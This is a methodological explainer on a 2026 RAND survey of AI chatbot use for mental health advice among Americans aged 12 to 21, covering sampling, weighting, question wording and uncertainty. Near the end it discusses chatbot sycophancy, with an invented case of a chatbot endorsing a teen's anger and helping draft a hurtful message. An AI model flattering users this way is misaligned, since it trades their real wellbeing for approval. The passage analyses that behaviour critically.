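# The RAND survey behind the 2026 finding that nearly 1 in 5 young Americans use AI chatbots for mental health advice

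## The survey, its main results and the terms needed to read them

In November 2025 RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used an AI chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. AI chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI, which reply to a user's messages in ordinary language. After the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the population, 19.2% said they had. The medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics* published the results on June 1, 2026. RAND's accompanying release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), compares this figure with 13.1% in a similar earlier survey and reports a rise of more than 40% in a year.

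The journal article, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), converts the 19.2% into 8,207,180 people out of a population of 42,825,655. This is an estimate scaled up from 1,009 respondents, each of whom represents about 42,400 people on average. Even "about 8.2 million" is probably slightly more precise than the survey can support.

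In RAND's release, 19.8% of the young people surveyed reported receiving counseling from a mental health professional, almost the same share as had used a chatbot for mental health advice. RAND does not state in the release what period the counseling question covered, so the two shares may cover different periods.

Of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told no one about it. Since users are about a fifth of the total, the monthly users are roughly 8% of everyone aged 12 to 21, or about 3.5 million people. The percentages for users are based on far fewer answers than the headline figure. If the raw share of users in the sample was close to the adjusted one, there were fewer than 200 of them. RAND's researchers caution that the 91.7% may reflect the tendency of chatbots to flatter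 their users more than the quality of the advice. Use was more common among females, those aged 18 to 21, and those who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health.

### Who ran it and who paid

The study has thirteen authors. Seven work at RAND, including the lead author, Ryan McBain, a senior policy researcher. The others are at Harvard Medical School, the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, the MIT Media Lab and the Brown University School of Public Health. Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026), an August interview with co-author Hao Yu, instead names Yu as the study's leader and gives the number of participants as 1,727. RAND invited that many young people, and 1,009 of them responded.

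In *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) advises reporters to find out who paid for a survey and whether the payer has a stake in the results. The National Institute of Mental Health, the US government's agency for mental health research, supported this study. The respondents came from the American Youth Panel, a standing group of young survey takers that the Gates Foundation sponsors, according to RAND's page on the panel. RAND names no AI company as a funder of the study or the panel.

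### The earlier survey

The earlier figure of 13.1% came from much the same team. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, published in *JAMA Network Open* on November 7, 2025, and estimated that it represented about 5.4 million people. The two surveys are easy to confuse because RAND collected the later results in the same month that the earlier ones were published.

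| | Earlier survey | November 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Field dates | February to March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,058 | 1,009 |
| Age range | 12 to 21 | 12 to 21 |
| Share who had sought mental health advice from AI | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Publication | November 7, 2025 | June 1, 2026 |

The field dates are eight or nine months apart, somewhat less than the "year" in RAND's release. Some coverage makes the gap even longer. *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) dates the 13.1% to 2024, before the team had surveyed anyone.

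### Terms for reading the figures

Both studies are cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned a group of people at one point in time and did not follow them afterward. *Cross‐Sectional Studies* (Baumeister, Kocher and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the method, describes the result as a snapshot of a population. Suppose a researcher questions 100 pupils at a large school in March, and 13 say they have asked a chatbot for advice. In November the researcher questions 100 other pupils, and 19 say so. The share has risen by six percentage points, but no pupil answered twice, so the researcher cannot identify anyone who started between the surveys. Cross-sectional studies are also poor at showing what came first. For instance, the link between chatbot use and talking with a physician would look the same whether using a chatbot had led young people to see a doctor or seeing a doctor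 had left them wanting more help.

The American Youth Panel, which RAND launched in 2024, can supply roughly 2,000 respondents. It is a probability panel, so RAND recruited its members by drawing home addresses at random, and young people could not sign themselves up. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, explains in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* that the pollster behind a probability panel knows the chance of selecting each address. If a pollster draws 5,000 addresses at random from a list of 1,000,000, every address has a 1 in 200 chance, and a teenager who loves surveys or chatbots cannot improve it. But the pollster does not know the chance that a selected household will agree to join, or that a member will answer a given survey.

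Probability sampling still improves accuracy considerably. Pew compared three probability panels of US adults with three opt-in samples, whose members had joined through advertisements or reward sites or had enrolled on their own. On 28 measures with reliable official figures, such as smoking and marital status, the probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew did not test panels of teenagers, so these results are only a rough guide to the RAND survey's accuracy, but they suggest that even a well-run probability panel can be off by a couple of points.

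People who answer surveys never match the population exactly, so researchers correct for this with a survey weight, a number that sets how much each respondent's answer counts. The earlier survey needed a large correction. Only 147 of its 1,058 respondents (13.9%) were aged 18 to 21, while that age group makes up 37.0% of the target population. McBain and colleagues therefore weighted the responses so that each of the 147 represented about 103,000 people on average, compared with about 28,000 for each respondent aged 12 to 14.

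Weighting raised the estimate from about 10% to 13.1% because the older respondents were more likely to have sought mental health advice from AI. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, and the published figures imply just under 8% among those aged 12 to 17. Weighting also made the estimate more sensitive to individual answers from the older group. One person aged 18 to 21 answering yes instead of no would have moved the national estimate by a quarter of a percentage point, more than three times the effect of a 13-year-old. And weighting corrects only for imbalances that researchers can measure. If 19-year-olds who join survey panels are also more likely to confide in chatbots than other 19-year-olds, giving their answers more weight does not correct for that difference.

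Even a perfectly random sample would miss the true share by some amount, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how much. McBain and colleagues' abstract gives these intervals for the differences between groups but not for the 19.2%. A textbook calculation that treats the 1,009 respondents as a simple random sample gives a range of about 16.8% to 21.6%, or 7.2 to 9.3 million people. If RAND repeated the survey 100 times with fresh samples and calculated a range the same way each time, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true share. The real interval for the November 2025 survey is probably wider, because unequal weights make an estimate vary more from sample to sample.

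The interval also accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in who is surveyed. A larger sample would not reduce the error that arises when a 13-year-old misunderstands the question or does not want to admit to the behavior. AAPOR similarly tells reporters that more interviews reduce sampling error, but that other factors may matter more in judging a survey.

The share of young people who reported the behavior rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, an increase of 6.1 percentage points, or about six more people in every hundred. RAND's "more than 40%" describes the same increase as a relative change, which is the rise as a proportion of the starting share. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, calculates this in *Percentage change* (2021) by dividing the later number by the earlier one, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100. Here that gives about 47%.

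People mix the two up "all the time," the data journalist Jennifer LaFleur told The Journalist's Resource, a site that helps reporters use research. Relative change is also sensitive to rounding when the starting share is small. The Harvard Gazette reported a 60% increase, probably because someone worked from the round fractions in the interview. A rise from one in eight (12.5%) to one in five (20%) is an increase of exactly 60%.

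### Three questions about the finding

How much weight the 19.2% can carry, alone or as half of a comparison, depends on three questions.

McBain and colleagues describe the November 2025 survey as nationally representative and extrapolate its results to 42.8 million people. The 1,009 young people who responded had already joined a panel, and about 700 others who were invited did not respond. In the earlier study, the team limited its claims to English speakers with internet access.

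The paper's main outcome is any prior use of AI chatbots for mental health advice. A young person who sent ChatGPT one message after a bad day at school counts, and so does one who talked with a chatbot about depression every night for months. The researchers use "mental health advice" to mean help sought in certain moods, and they did not ask about diagnoses, as Psychiatric News Alert points out. Yu told the Harvard Gazette that nearly 20 percent of young people "are using AI for mental health advice," which is a stronger claim than that they have ever done so.

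The two surveys may not measure the same thing. The earlier one drew on different panels, and its question listed feeling sad, angry or nervous, but not "stressed." Baumeister and colleagues warn that a change in how researchers draw samples or measure an outcome can make a trend appear where none exists. The increase from 13.1% to 19.2% could come from more young people turning to chatbots, a broader question, a different sample, or some mixture of these.

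## How the November 2025 sample was recruited and weighted

Most members of the American Youth Panel joined because someone in their home answered a letter from RAND. *Students Lose Interest in Math*, by Schwartz, Bozick and colleagues, describes how RAND recruited the first members in 2024. The panel had 1,138 members at the time of writing, and RAND planned to add another 1,000 in spring 2025. The paper's recruitment figures therefore cover only a little over half of the people RAND could have invited to the November 2025 survey, and the later recruits may have joined at different rates.

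### From the mailbox to the panel

RAND used a list of homes likely to include someone aged 12 to 21, because most American homes have nobody that age and writing to addresses completely at random would have cost too much. The list came from Marketing Systems Group, a company that supplies samples to pollsters. The company matched the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses against public records, phone directories, census data and consumer surveys, and kept only the homes where at least two sources indicated a resident of the right age.

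RAND then drew 13,000 addresses at random from each of five areas: California, Florida, New York, Texas and the rest of the country. The Gates Foundation, which pays for the panel, was particularly interested in those four states. They received 80% of the 65,000 letters but have about a third of the US population, so RAND was several times more likely to write to a teenager's home in Texas than to one in Ohio.

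Each envelope contained a brochure, an enrollment code and a $2 bill that showed through a window. The letter invited one adult in the household to join RAND's adult panel, the American Life Panel, online. 5,014 adults joined, or 7.7% of the addresses. Of these, 463 were aged 18 to 21, and RAND enrolled them directly in the youth panel. Another 1,382 were older and had a child aged 12 to 17 at home.

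Because the letter invited only one adult, a 19-year-old living with parents could join only by accepting the invitation before a parent did. The older part of the panel may therefore overrepresent young people who live on their own, but RAND does not report whether it does.

RAND recruited younger members through their parents. It asked the 1,382 newly recruited parents and 346 existing adult panel members with a child of the right age whether they would enroll their children. It then invited the 1,026 children whose parents had agreed, and 631 joined.

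The panel had grown to about 2,000 members by August 2025 and was still recruiting (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025, *Principals See Many Benefits of Cell Phone Policies, but Youth Remain Skeptical*). About 900 parents have a child aged 12 to 17 in the youth panel, according to RAND's *American Parents Panel* page. Since parents can enroll more than one child, some members are siblings.

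RAND invited 1,727 young people to take the November 2025 survey and 1,009 finished, a completion rate of 58.4%, according to AJMC's news report on the study, *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). The panel has about 2,000 members, so RAND must have invited most of them. The Harvard Gazette's count of 1,727 participants includes the 718 people who did not finish.

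AJMC names the American Life Panel as the source of the sample, while RAND names the American Youth Panel. Both names refer to one recruitment system, since RAND built the youth panel as an extension of the American Life Panel, its adult panel, and members aged 18 to 21 joined through the adult panel's website. Psychiatric Times (2025) names only the American Youth Panel as the source of the earlier survey, but that survey also used a panel run by the polling company Ipsos.

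### How parents give permission

Parents who enroll a child can give blanket permission or decide survey by survey. If they give blanket permission (RAND's "green light" group), RAND emails or texts each survey directly to the child. If they decide survey by survey (the "yellow light" group), RAND emails them a description of the content, and the child gets the survey only after they approve it. Parents who refuse altogether are the "red light" group. Schwartz and colleagues do not report how many parents chose each option.

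Whether parents give blanket permission or approve each survey could matter a great deal, because most users keep this kind of chatbot use to themselves. Suppose a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT about her panic attacks and has told nobody. If her parents gave blanket permission, she can take the survey on her phone without them learning what it asks. If they approve each survey, they may already know that this one covers chatbots and mental health. They might refuse, or she might skip the survey in case they ask about it, or answer no to be safe.

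This is an inference from the panel's design. McBain and colleagues do not compare the two consent groups in their abstract, and RAND's description of the panel does not suggest that parents see their children's answers. But there is some evidence that adolescents hold back when they think their parents might find out. *Observational research with adolescents*, an article on parental permission, cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which only 1% reported suicidal thoughts when told that researchers would share information with their parents, while more did so when promised confidentiality. Any effect in the RAND survey should be much weaker, because nobody told respondents that their parents would be informed.

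Requiring permission also changes who takes part. Both of RAND's options are forms of active consent, where a parent has to say yes, rather than passive consent, where the child takes part unless a parent objects. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 30–60% took part under active consent and 90–100% under passive consent. In some of the studies it cites, active consent left too few boys, older adolescents, members of ethnic minorities and pupils with lower grades. *Methods, strategies, and incentives to increase response to mental health surveys*, a systematic review, includes one trial that randomly assigned schools to one type of consent or the other. Response rates were 29% with active consent and 79% with passive consent, but the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias.

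RAND's figures are consistent with this. It had 1,728 parents to ask and received permission for 1,026 children. At most about 59% of the parents agreed, since some may have enrolled more than one child. Weighting can correct a shortage of boys or Hispanic teenagers, but not a shortage of teenagers whose parents would not want them to answer questions about their feelings.

Respondents aged 18 to 21 did not need anyone's permission to take part. If some minors hid their chatbot use, the survey would understate the national share and exaggerate the gap between older and younger respondents.

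### How RAND weights the answers

McBain and colleagues' abstract gives weighted results, but not the traits they used for weighting or the design effect. AJMC adds only that the weights aligned the sample with US population demographics. The best available guide is Schwartz and colleagues' detailed description of the weighting for the panel's first survey, which 724 members completed in 2024.

| Share of sample or population | Before weighting | After weighting | US population aged 12 to 21 |
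|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 57.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 9.5% | 11.5% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 25.4% | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| Born in the United States | 94.9% | 95.2% | 92.6% |

The population figures come from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. If gender were the only imbalance, RAND could count each male respondent 1.21 times (51.3 divided by 42.3) and each female respondent 0.84 times. But the sample also had too many White respondents, and reducing their weight can upset the gender balance if, for example, an unusually large share of them are female.

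Raking adjusts survey weights so that the sample matches the population on several traits. The researcher adjusts the weights to match on gender, then race, then birthplace, and then starts again with gender. Each round disturbs the earlier matches less than the one before, and the researcher stops when the changes become negligible. Pew Research Center uses a similar repeated adjustment for its teen surveys. RAND raked separately within groups based on school enrollment, such as middle school and high school students.

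Raking can give a few respondents very large weights. If a sample contains only two foreign-born Black boys in high school, each may represent many others, and one careless answer from either could shift the results. RAND therefore trimmed the weights by capping the largest 5% and spreading the excess over the other respondents, which kept the total the same.

Trimming the weights makes the sample match the population less closely. After weighting, Black respondents made up 11.5% of the sample, compared with 13.4% of the population. The share born in the United States was slightly further from the population figure after weighting than before.

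Diliberti and colleagues report that for a survey in early 2025, RAND added region, metropolitan status and school enrollment to the traits used for weighting. Neither that list nor the 2024 one includes the respondent's state, even though RAND had sent most of its letters to four states. Weighting by region would correct part of the imbalance by raising the Midwest, which contains none of the four, to its proper share. But Texas and Florida are both in the South, so their teenagers would still represent many from Alabama and Kentucky. This would distort the 19.2% only if chatbot use in Texas and Florida differs from that in other Southern states.

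### The margin of error

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, and the design effect measures by how much. For weighting alone, a common approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. If half the respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the average squared weight is 5 and the square of the average weight is 4, so the design effect is 5 divided by 4, or 1.25.

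The 2024 survey had a design effect of 1.26, almost the same as in this example, so its 724 answers were about as informative as 575 answers from a simple random sample.

Multiplying the textbook margin of error for 19.2% by the square root of the design effect gives the adjusted margin for the November 2025 survey. The table shows this margin using the 2024 design effect and a more pessimistic value of 2.

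| Design effect | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin of error (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 1,009 | ±2.4 | 16.8% to 21.6% | 7.2 to 9.3 |
| 1.26 | 801 | ±2.7 | 16.5% to 21.9% | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| 2 | 505 | ±3.4 | 15.8% to 22.6% | 6.8 to 9.7 |

The design effect for November was probably between 1.26 and 2. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having sought advice from a chatbot were 2.10 times as high for females as for males, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.36 to 3.23. A simple random sample of the same size would have given an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.9. The greater width of the published interval implies a design effect of about 1.7. That is a rough upper guess, since the researchers' adjustment for other traits probably accounts for some of the extra width.

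Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a similar survey in fall 2025 gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for 1,458 teenagers, which implies a design effect of about 1.65.

Age imbalance should have reduced precision less in November than in the earlier survey, in which only 13.9% of respondents were 18 or older. In November, the median age was 17 and the middle half of respondents were between 15 and 18, so at least a quarter were 18 or older. A quarter is still below the 37% in the population, but much closer to it.

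Oversampling four states could raise the design effect. If the respondents were distributed across states in the same proportions as the 2024 letters, a full correction by state would by itself produce a design effect of about 2.4. RAND may not have made that correction, and the 2025 recruits may have come from a different mix of states. But the possibility is a good reason not to assume a design effect of 1.26 for every survey from this panel.

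Siblings in the sample make the survey's estimates slightly less certain, because two teenagers in the same home tend to give more similar answers than two strangers. In the early 2025 survey, 142 of 1,551 respondents shared a household with another panel member, which Diliberti and colleagues considered too few to adjust for.

### Response rates

The 58.4% completion rate covers only people already on the panel. A cumulative response rate also accounts for nonresponse at earlier stages, starting with households that did not answer the recruitment letter.

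| Stage | Invited | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to homes, 2024 | 65,000 addresses | 5,014 adults | 7.7% |
| Children with a parent's permission, 2024 | 1,026 | 631 | 61.5% |
| November 2025 survey | 1,727 | 1,009 | 58.4% |

For people aged 18 to 21, multiplying 7.7% by 58.4% gives about 4.5%. Minors also had to accept their own invitation, which brings their rate down to about 2.8%. That is still too high because it ignores the parents who refused. If 59% of parents agreed, the highest share consistent with RAND's figures, the rate for minors falls to about 1.6%.

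These numbers are rough. They come from applying the 2024 recruitment rates to the whole panel and assuming that both age groups finished the November survey at the same rate. Counting vacant homes as refusals makes the rates look somewhat worse than they were, while not accounting for people who have since left the panel makes them look better.

Low cumulative response rates are normal for this kind of panel. In a 2023 survey, Pew Research Center (2023) got responses from 92% of the panel members it sampled (8,842 of 9,577), but the cumulative rate was only 3%. NORC (2025), a research organization at the University of Chicago, reports a higher cumulative rate of 10.3% for a survey of teenagers. It recruited 26.3% of households, kept 78% of them on the panel and got answers from 50.1% of the teenagers it invited.

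### What a low response rate does to the estimate

Nonresponse bias arises when people who do not answer a survey differ from those who do on what it measures. Its size is the share of people who did not answer multiplied by that difference. At the last stage alone, 41.6% of those invited did not finish. If 10% of those nonrespondents had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, the figure for everyone invited would be 15.4% instead of 19.2%. If 30% had, it would be 23.7%. If their rate matched the respondents' rate, there would be no bias, however many people did not finish.

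When more than 95% of the people approached, counting from the first mailing, never answer, the bias is nearly as large as the difference between people who respond and people who don't. A low response rate therefore makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that there is one. According to AJMC, the researchers acknowledge that the completion rate may introduce nonresponse bias.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Young people who join an online panel may spend more time online than others their age, and so may be more likely to have tried a chatbot for almost anything, which would make the 19.2% estimate too high. But teenagers who are depressed or overwhelmed may ignore a survey invitation and may also be more likely than most to confide in a chatbot, which would make the estimate too low.

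Weighting is unlikely to remove either bias, because none of the traits in RAND's published lists measures time spent online or distress. Diliberti and colleagues warn that school principals who join RAND's panel and answer its surveys probably differ from other principals in important ways that nobody can observe. There is no obvious reason why the same problem would not apply to teenagers.

Pew's comparison of survey panels is somewhat reassuring because the probability panels came fairly close to official figures, even though such panels usually have very low cumulative response rates. But there is no official count of how many teenagers have asked a chatbot for help, so the survey's estimate of that can't be checked in the same way.

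### Who the panel leaves out

Some young people could not have taken part. Schwartz and colleagues describe the panel as covering English speakers who do not live in institutions, and say its surveys are conducted online and only in English.

The language restriction excludes some recent immigrants and probably helps explain why only 5.1% of the 2024 respondents were born abroad, compared with 7.4% of the population. The letters and consent forms were probably only in English too, so a bilingual 15-year-old whose parents read only Spanish might never have received an invitation. Pew Research Center offers its teen survey in English and Spanish.

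Young people in institutions, such as juvenile detention centers and long-term psychiatric facilities, are a small group but relevant to a study of mental health. Homeless young people have no address where a letter could reach them. The sample may also have missed families that had recently moved, because the commercial records RAND used may not have linked them to their new homes.

The need for internet access is less of an obstacle. Pollard and Baird (2017) report in *The RAND American Life Panel* that some members of the adult panel used internet devices that RAND provided. RAND does not mention a similar arrangement for the youth panel. Still, hardly any young Americans are completely offline, and those who are cannot use chatbots. If they made up 3% of the age group, including them would lower the estimate only from 19.2% to 18.6%.

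Both RAND and the journal article call the survey "nationally representative." For this panel, that means RAND chose addresses at random from a list covering much of the country and weighted the answers to match the population on certain traits. Diliberti and colleagues more carefully describe an earlier sample as representative "at least with respect to observed characteristics." The phrase does not mean that every young person could have been chosen, or that the respondents use chatbots as other people their age do.

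The estimate of 8.2 million users is based on a population of 42.8 million, roughly the number of all Americans aged 12 to 21. That total includes young people RAND could not reach because they speak no English or live in institutions. The estimate assumes that they are as likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice as those RAND could reach.

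## What the questions asked and what the answers can mean

In its release, RAND paraphrases the question behind the 19.2% as asking about "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed." Neither the release nor the paper's abstract includes the questionnaire, so the wording respondents saw may have differed slightly.

According to AJMC's account of the survey, respondents first learned that ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Meta AI, Snap's My AI and Character.AI count as AI chatbots. They then said whether they had ever used one for mental health advice, how often, how helpful they found the responses and whether they had told anyone. Everyone, including those who had never used a chatbot, also said whether they had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months.

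The published accounts leave unclear whether respondents in November saw the words "mental health" or whether, as in the earlier survey, the researchers added that label afterward. The wording could affect the answers, since a 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT how to calm down before a piano recital would probably say yes to a question about feeling nervous but might say no to one about mental health.

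### What each part of the question covers

The word "ever" sets no time limit. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, so for most respondents the question covered about three years. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up on it stays in the count until they turn 22. The Houston television station KPRC, in *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental* (2026), reports that 19.2% used chatbots for this purpose "in 2025," but that figure also covers use in earlier years.

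The question named five quite different chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are general assistants, My AI is part of the messaging app Snapchat, and Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Naming them helps a 12-year-old realize that My AI counts, even if they chat with it every day without thinking of it as an "AI chatbot." The survey did not separate general chatbots from those built to provide therapy, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026). Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether borderline products counted, such as the AI-written answers above Google's search results.

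"Advice or help" covers almost anything useful a chatbot can produce, from a breathing exercise to a draft of an apology. Nearly everyone aged 12 to 21 has at some point felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so the list of feelings excludes hardly anyone. In effect, the question separates young people who have turned to a chatbot when they felt that way from those who haven't.

None of these feelings is a disorder. *Recent Trends in Mental Health and Substance Use Concerns Among Adolescents* (Panchal, 2024), an analysis for the health policy organization KFF, describes a major depressive episode as at least two weeks of depressed mood or lost interest in daily activities, plus most of a set of other symptoms. *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* (Panchal, 2026) reports that about 15% of US adolescents had such an episode in 2024, and 19% had moderate to severe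 symptoms of anxiety. A respondent to RAND's survey could say yes after feeling bad for one afternoon. Some who said yes surely had depression or an anxiety disorder, but there is no way to tell how many.

Using a chatbot for advice also differs from therapy, in which a trained professional treats someone, usually over a series of sessions. A teenager who asks Gemini what to say to a friend after a fight has not received therapy or mental health care. Public discussion of the surveys often blurs this distinction. RAND titled a March 2026 podcast about the earlier survey *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?*, and the Harvard Gazette introduced the later results as a rise in the use of chatbots for "mental health care."

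Companionship is harder to classify. On the podcast, the lead author, Ryan McBain, described millions of people using AI for "social, relational, emotional purposes" to help them cope, much as they might use a therapist or a friend. The survey question probably captures some of this use, but a teenager who talks with a Character.AI persona every night for company may not be looking for advice, and loneliness is not among the four feelings on the list.

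### Cases that test the definition

The table applies RAND's paraphrase of the question literally to some invented cases.

| Case | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A student stressed about an exam asks ChatGPT for a study plan | Yes | The student was stressed and wanted help |
| A boy angry with his father types out the whole story and wants no advice | Unclear | He must decide whether venting is "help" |
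| A girl asks Gemini whether a friend's symptoms sound like depression | Only if she was upset herself | The question is about the mood of the person asking |
| A calm 20-year-old with an anxiety disorder asks about a drug's side effects | No | None of the four feelings applies |
| A 16-year-old asked My AI once, two years ago, how to stop feeling sad | Yes | The question sets no time limit and no minimum number of uses |

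Requests for study plans could inflate the estimate the most, because students under pressure often use chatbots for schoolwork. If a fifth of the yes answers came from such requests, the share who had sought help with their feelings would be 15.4%, or about 6.6 million people. The word "stressed," which the earlier survey's question did not include, makes it easier to read the question as including these requests.

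Most respondents probably understood that the researchers meant help with the feeling itself, though some may have taken the question literally. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that AJMC cites, 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI chatbot. Most of them have probably felt stressed over homework while using one. If all of those teenagers had said yes to RAND's question, the result would have been much closer to 64% than to 19.2%.

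The survey could miss the girl asking about her friend and the 20-year-old asking about side effects because it defines the behavior by the user's mood instead of the topic. Both ask about mental health, so missing them would make the estimate too low. McBain said on RAND's podcast that the team had looked through public collections of ChatGPT conversations and found people asking about medications and side effects, as well as constant sadness, breakups, awkward situations, sleep and work. McBain compared much of it to what people would discuss with a friend. The collections show that these kinds of conversation occur, but they aren't representative, so they don't show how common each kind is among young people.

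A 16-year-old who tried Snapchat's My AI once clearly counts as a yes, but others who had a single conversation two years ago will have forgotten it and answered no, so the survey may undercount the lightest users.

### Why the researchers used plain words

McBain and colleagues explain in the earlier paper that they chose everyday terms so that respondents as young as 12 would understand the question. They picked sadness, anger and nervousness as common emotional states associated with mental health needs.

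If the survey had instead asked whether respondents had used a chatbot "for mental health advice", the answers would have depended on how each person thinks about their own feelings. A 20-year-old who has been in therapy might use that phrase for a conversation about nerves before a job interview, while a 12-year-old might not use it for a similar conversation before a class presentation. That would exaggerate the difference between age groups. The phrase might also put off teenagers who are embarrassed to apply it to themselves.

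Plain words therefore make the answers easier to compare across ages. The cost is that passing moods and serious distress produce the same yes.

But a plainly worded question can still set a higher threshold. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, regularly asks high school students whether, in the past 12 months, they felt so sad or hopeless almost every day for at least two weeks that they stopped some of their usual activities. Kiplagat, Verlenden and colleagues (2026), in *Unmet Need for Mental Health Services Among High School Students*, report that 33.3% said yes in 2025. The question specifies a period, a duration and a consequence, and only its length makes it difficult. RAND could have kept its broad question and added a similar one. The share of chatbot users with long-lasting sadness would have been more informative about clinical need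 than the 19.2% alone.

This breadth fits McBain's view of mental health. On RAND's podcast, McBain described mental health as how people think or feel, with a smaller number needing medication or therapy. McBain argued that too narrow a definition would hide how many people rely on AI for emotional support, citing as an example a figure from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that about 0.01% of conversations relate to mental health emergencies.

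OpenAI's figure is small partly because emergencies are rare and partly because it is a share of conversations rather than people. If someone has had 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT and one was about feeling sad, that is 0.1% of the conversations, but RAND's survey would count the person as a user of chatbots for mental health advice. Even with identical definitions of mental health, the share of conversations about it would usually be far smaller than the share of people who had ever had such a conversation.

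McBain acknowledged that too broad a definition also causes problems, but had not really seen that happen. The study plan in the table suggests that it could happen here. The broad wording is reasonable for measuring how many young people have turned to a chatbot when upset, but much weaker for measuring how many use one in place of care.

### What users said about their use

The follow-up results describe only the users. There were about 190 of them if the unweighted share was close to the weighted one, and somewhat fewer if the sample underrepresented people aged 18 to 21.

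The table gives the results KPRC reports. The "less than monthly" figure is the remainder after subtracting the monthly, weekly and daily users. The number of respondents is based on an assumed 190 users, and the margins of error are based on a design effect of 1.7, the rough upper guess for this survey.

| Answer | Share of users | Respondents, about | Margin of error (percentage points) | Share of everyone aged 12 to 21 |
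|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often** | | | | |
| Daily or almost daily | 5.8% | 11 | ±4.3 | 1.1% |
| Weekly | 10.8% | 21 | ±5.8 | 2.1% |
| Monthly | 26.3% | 50 | ±8.2 | 5.0% |
| Less than monthly | 57.2% | 109 | ±9.2 | 11.0% |
| **How helpful** | | | | |
| Very | 25% | 48 | ±8.0 | 4.8% |
| Somewhat | 66.7% | 127 | ±8.7 | 12.8% |
| Not helpful | 8.3% | 16 | ±5.1 | 1.6% |
| **Whom they told** | | | | |
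| No one | 63.3% | 120 | ±8.9 | 12.2% |
| A friend | 28.0% | 53 | ±8.3 | 5.4% |
| A trusted adult | 16.4% | 31 | ±6.9 | 3.1% |

These margins are much wider than the one for the 19.2% because they are based on about a fifth as many people. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so it is more than twice as large here for a result of the same size. The share of users who used a chatbot at least monthly, estimated at 42.8%, could plausibly be anywhere from a third to just over half. The share who had told no one is still a majority at the low end of its range, about 54%, and the share who found the advice at least somewhat helpful is still a large majority at the low end of its own range.

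The estimate for daily use is especially uncertain because it rests on about 11 respondents, who represent roughly 480,000 young Americans. A symmetrical margin of error is a poor approximation for a share this small. A more suitable calculation gives a range of about 3% to 12% of users, or roughly 230,000 to nearly a million people.

### How often they use it

Most users (57.2%) sought advice less than once a month. This group includes both people who tried it once and people who do it every exam season, and the published accounts do not separate them. Another 16.6% sought advice at least weekly. They make up about 3% of everyone aged 12 to 21, or 1.4 million people, and are probably closer to what most readers picture when they hear that young people "use AI for mental health advice."

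The researchers suggest, in a passage KPRC quotes, that regular use may mean chatbots are filling a gap in emotional or psychological support, but frequency alone is weak evidence for this. A student who consults ChatGPT every week may have no one else to talk to, or may also see a therapist and like being able to ask questions late at night.

To identify a gap, researchers would have to ask whether users had wanted other help and failed to get it. The CDC asked high school students this about counseling in 2025. According to Kiplagat and colleagues, 15.4% said they had needed counseling or therapy but had not received it because of cost, not knowing where to get help or another reason, while 66.0% said they had not needed it. If RAND had asked the same question, it could have compared chatbot use between these two groups.

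### Why helpful advice may not be good advice

The 91.7% of users who found the advice helpful combines the quarter who called it very helpful with the two-thirds who called it somewhat helpful. A person might choose "somewhat" after getting a few obvious tips and feeling no worse.

A rating shows what a user thought of the advice, which is why the researchers warn about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and praise them even when they are wrong. Suppose a 15-year-old is furious that a friend left him out of a party. A chatbot agrees that the friend behaved terribly and helps him write an angry message. He feels supported and rates the advice very helpful, but the message ends the friendship. If the chatbot had asked whether there had been a misunderstanding, it might have helped him more but received a lower rating.

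Users may overrate a chatbot's advice for reasons besides flattery. They often cannot check what they read, and a confident but wrong explanation of a panic attack can be as comforting as a correct one. Someone who asks for help when nervous will usually feel calmer the next day whatever the chatbot wrote, and may credit the chatbot. The survey has no comparison group of young people who felt the same way and talked to a friend or did nothing.

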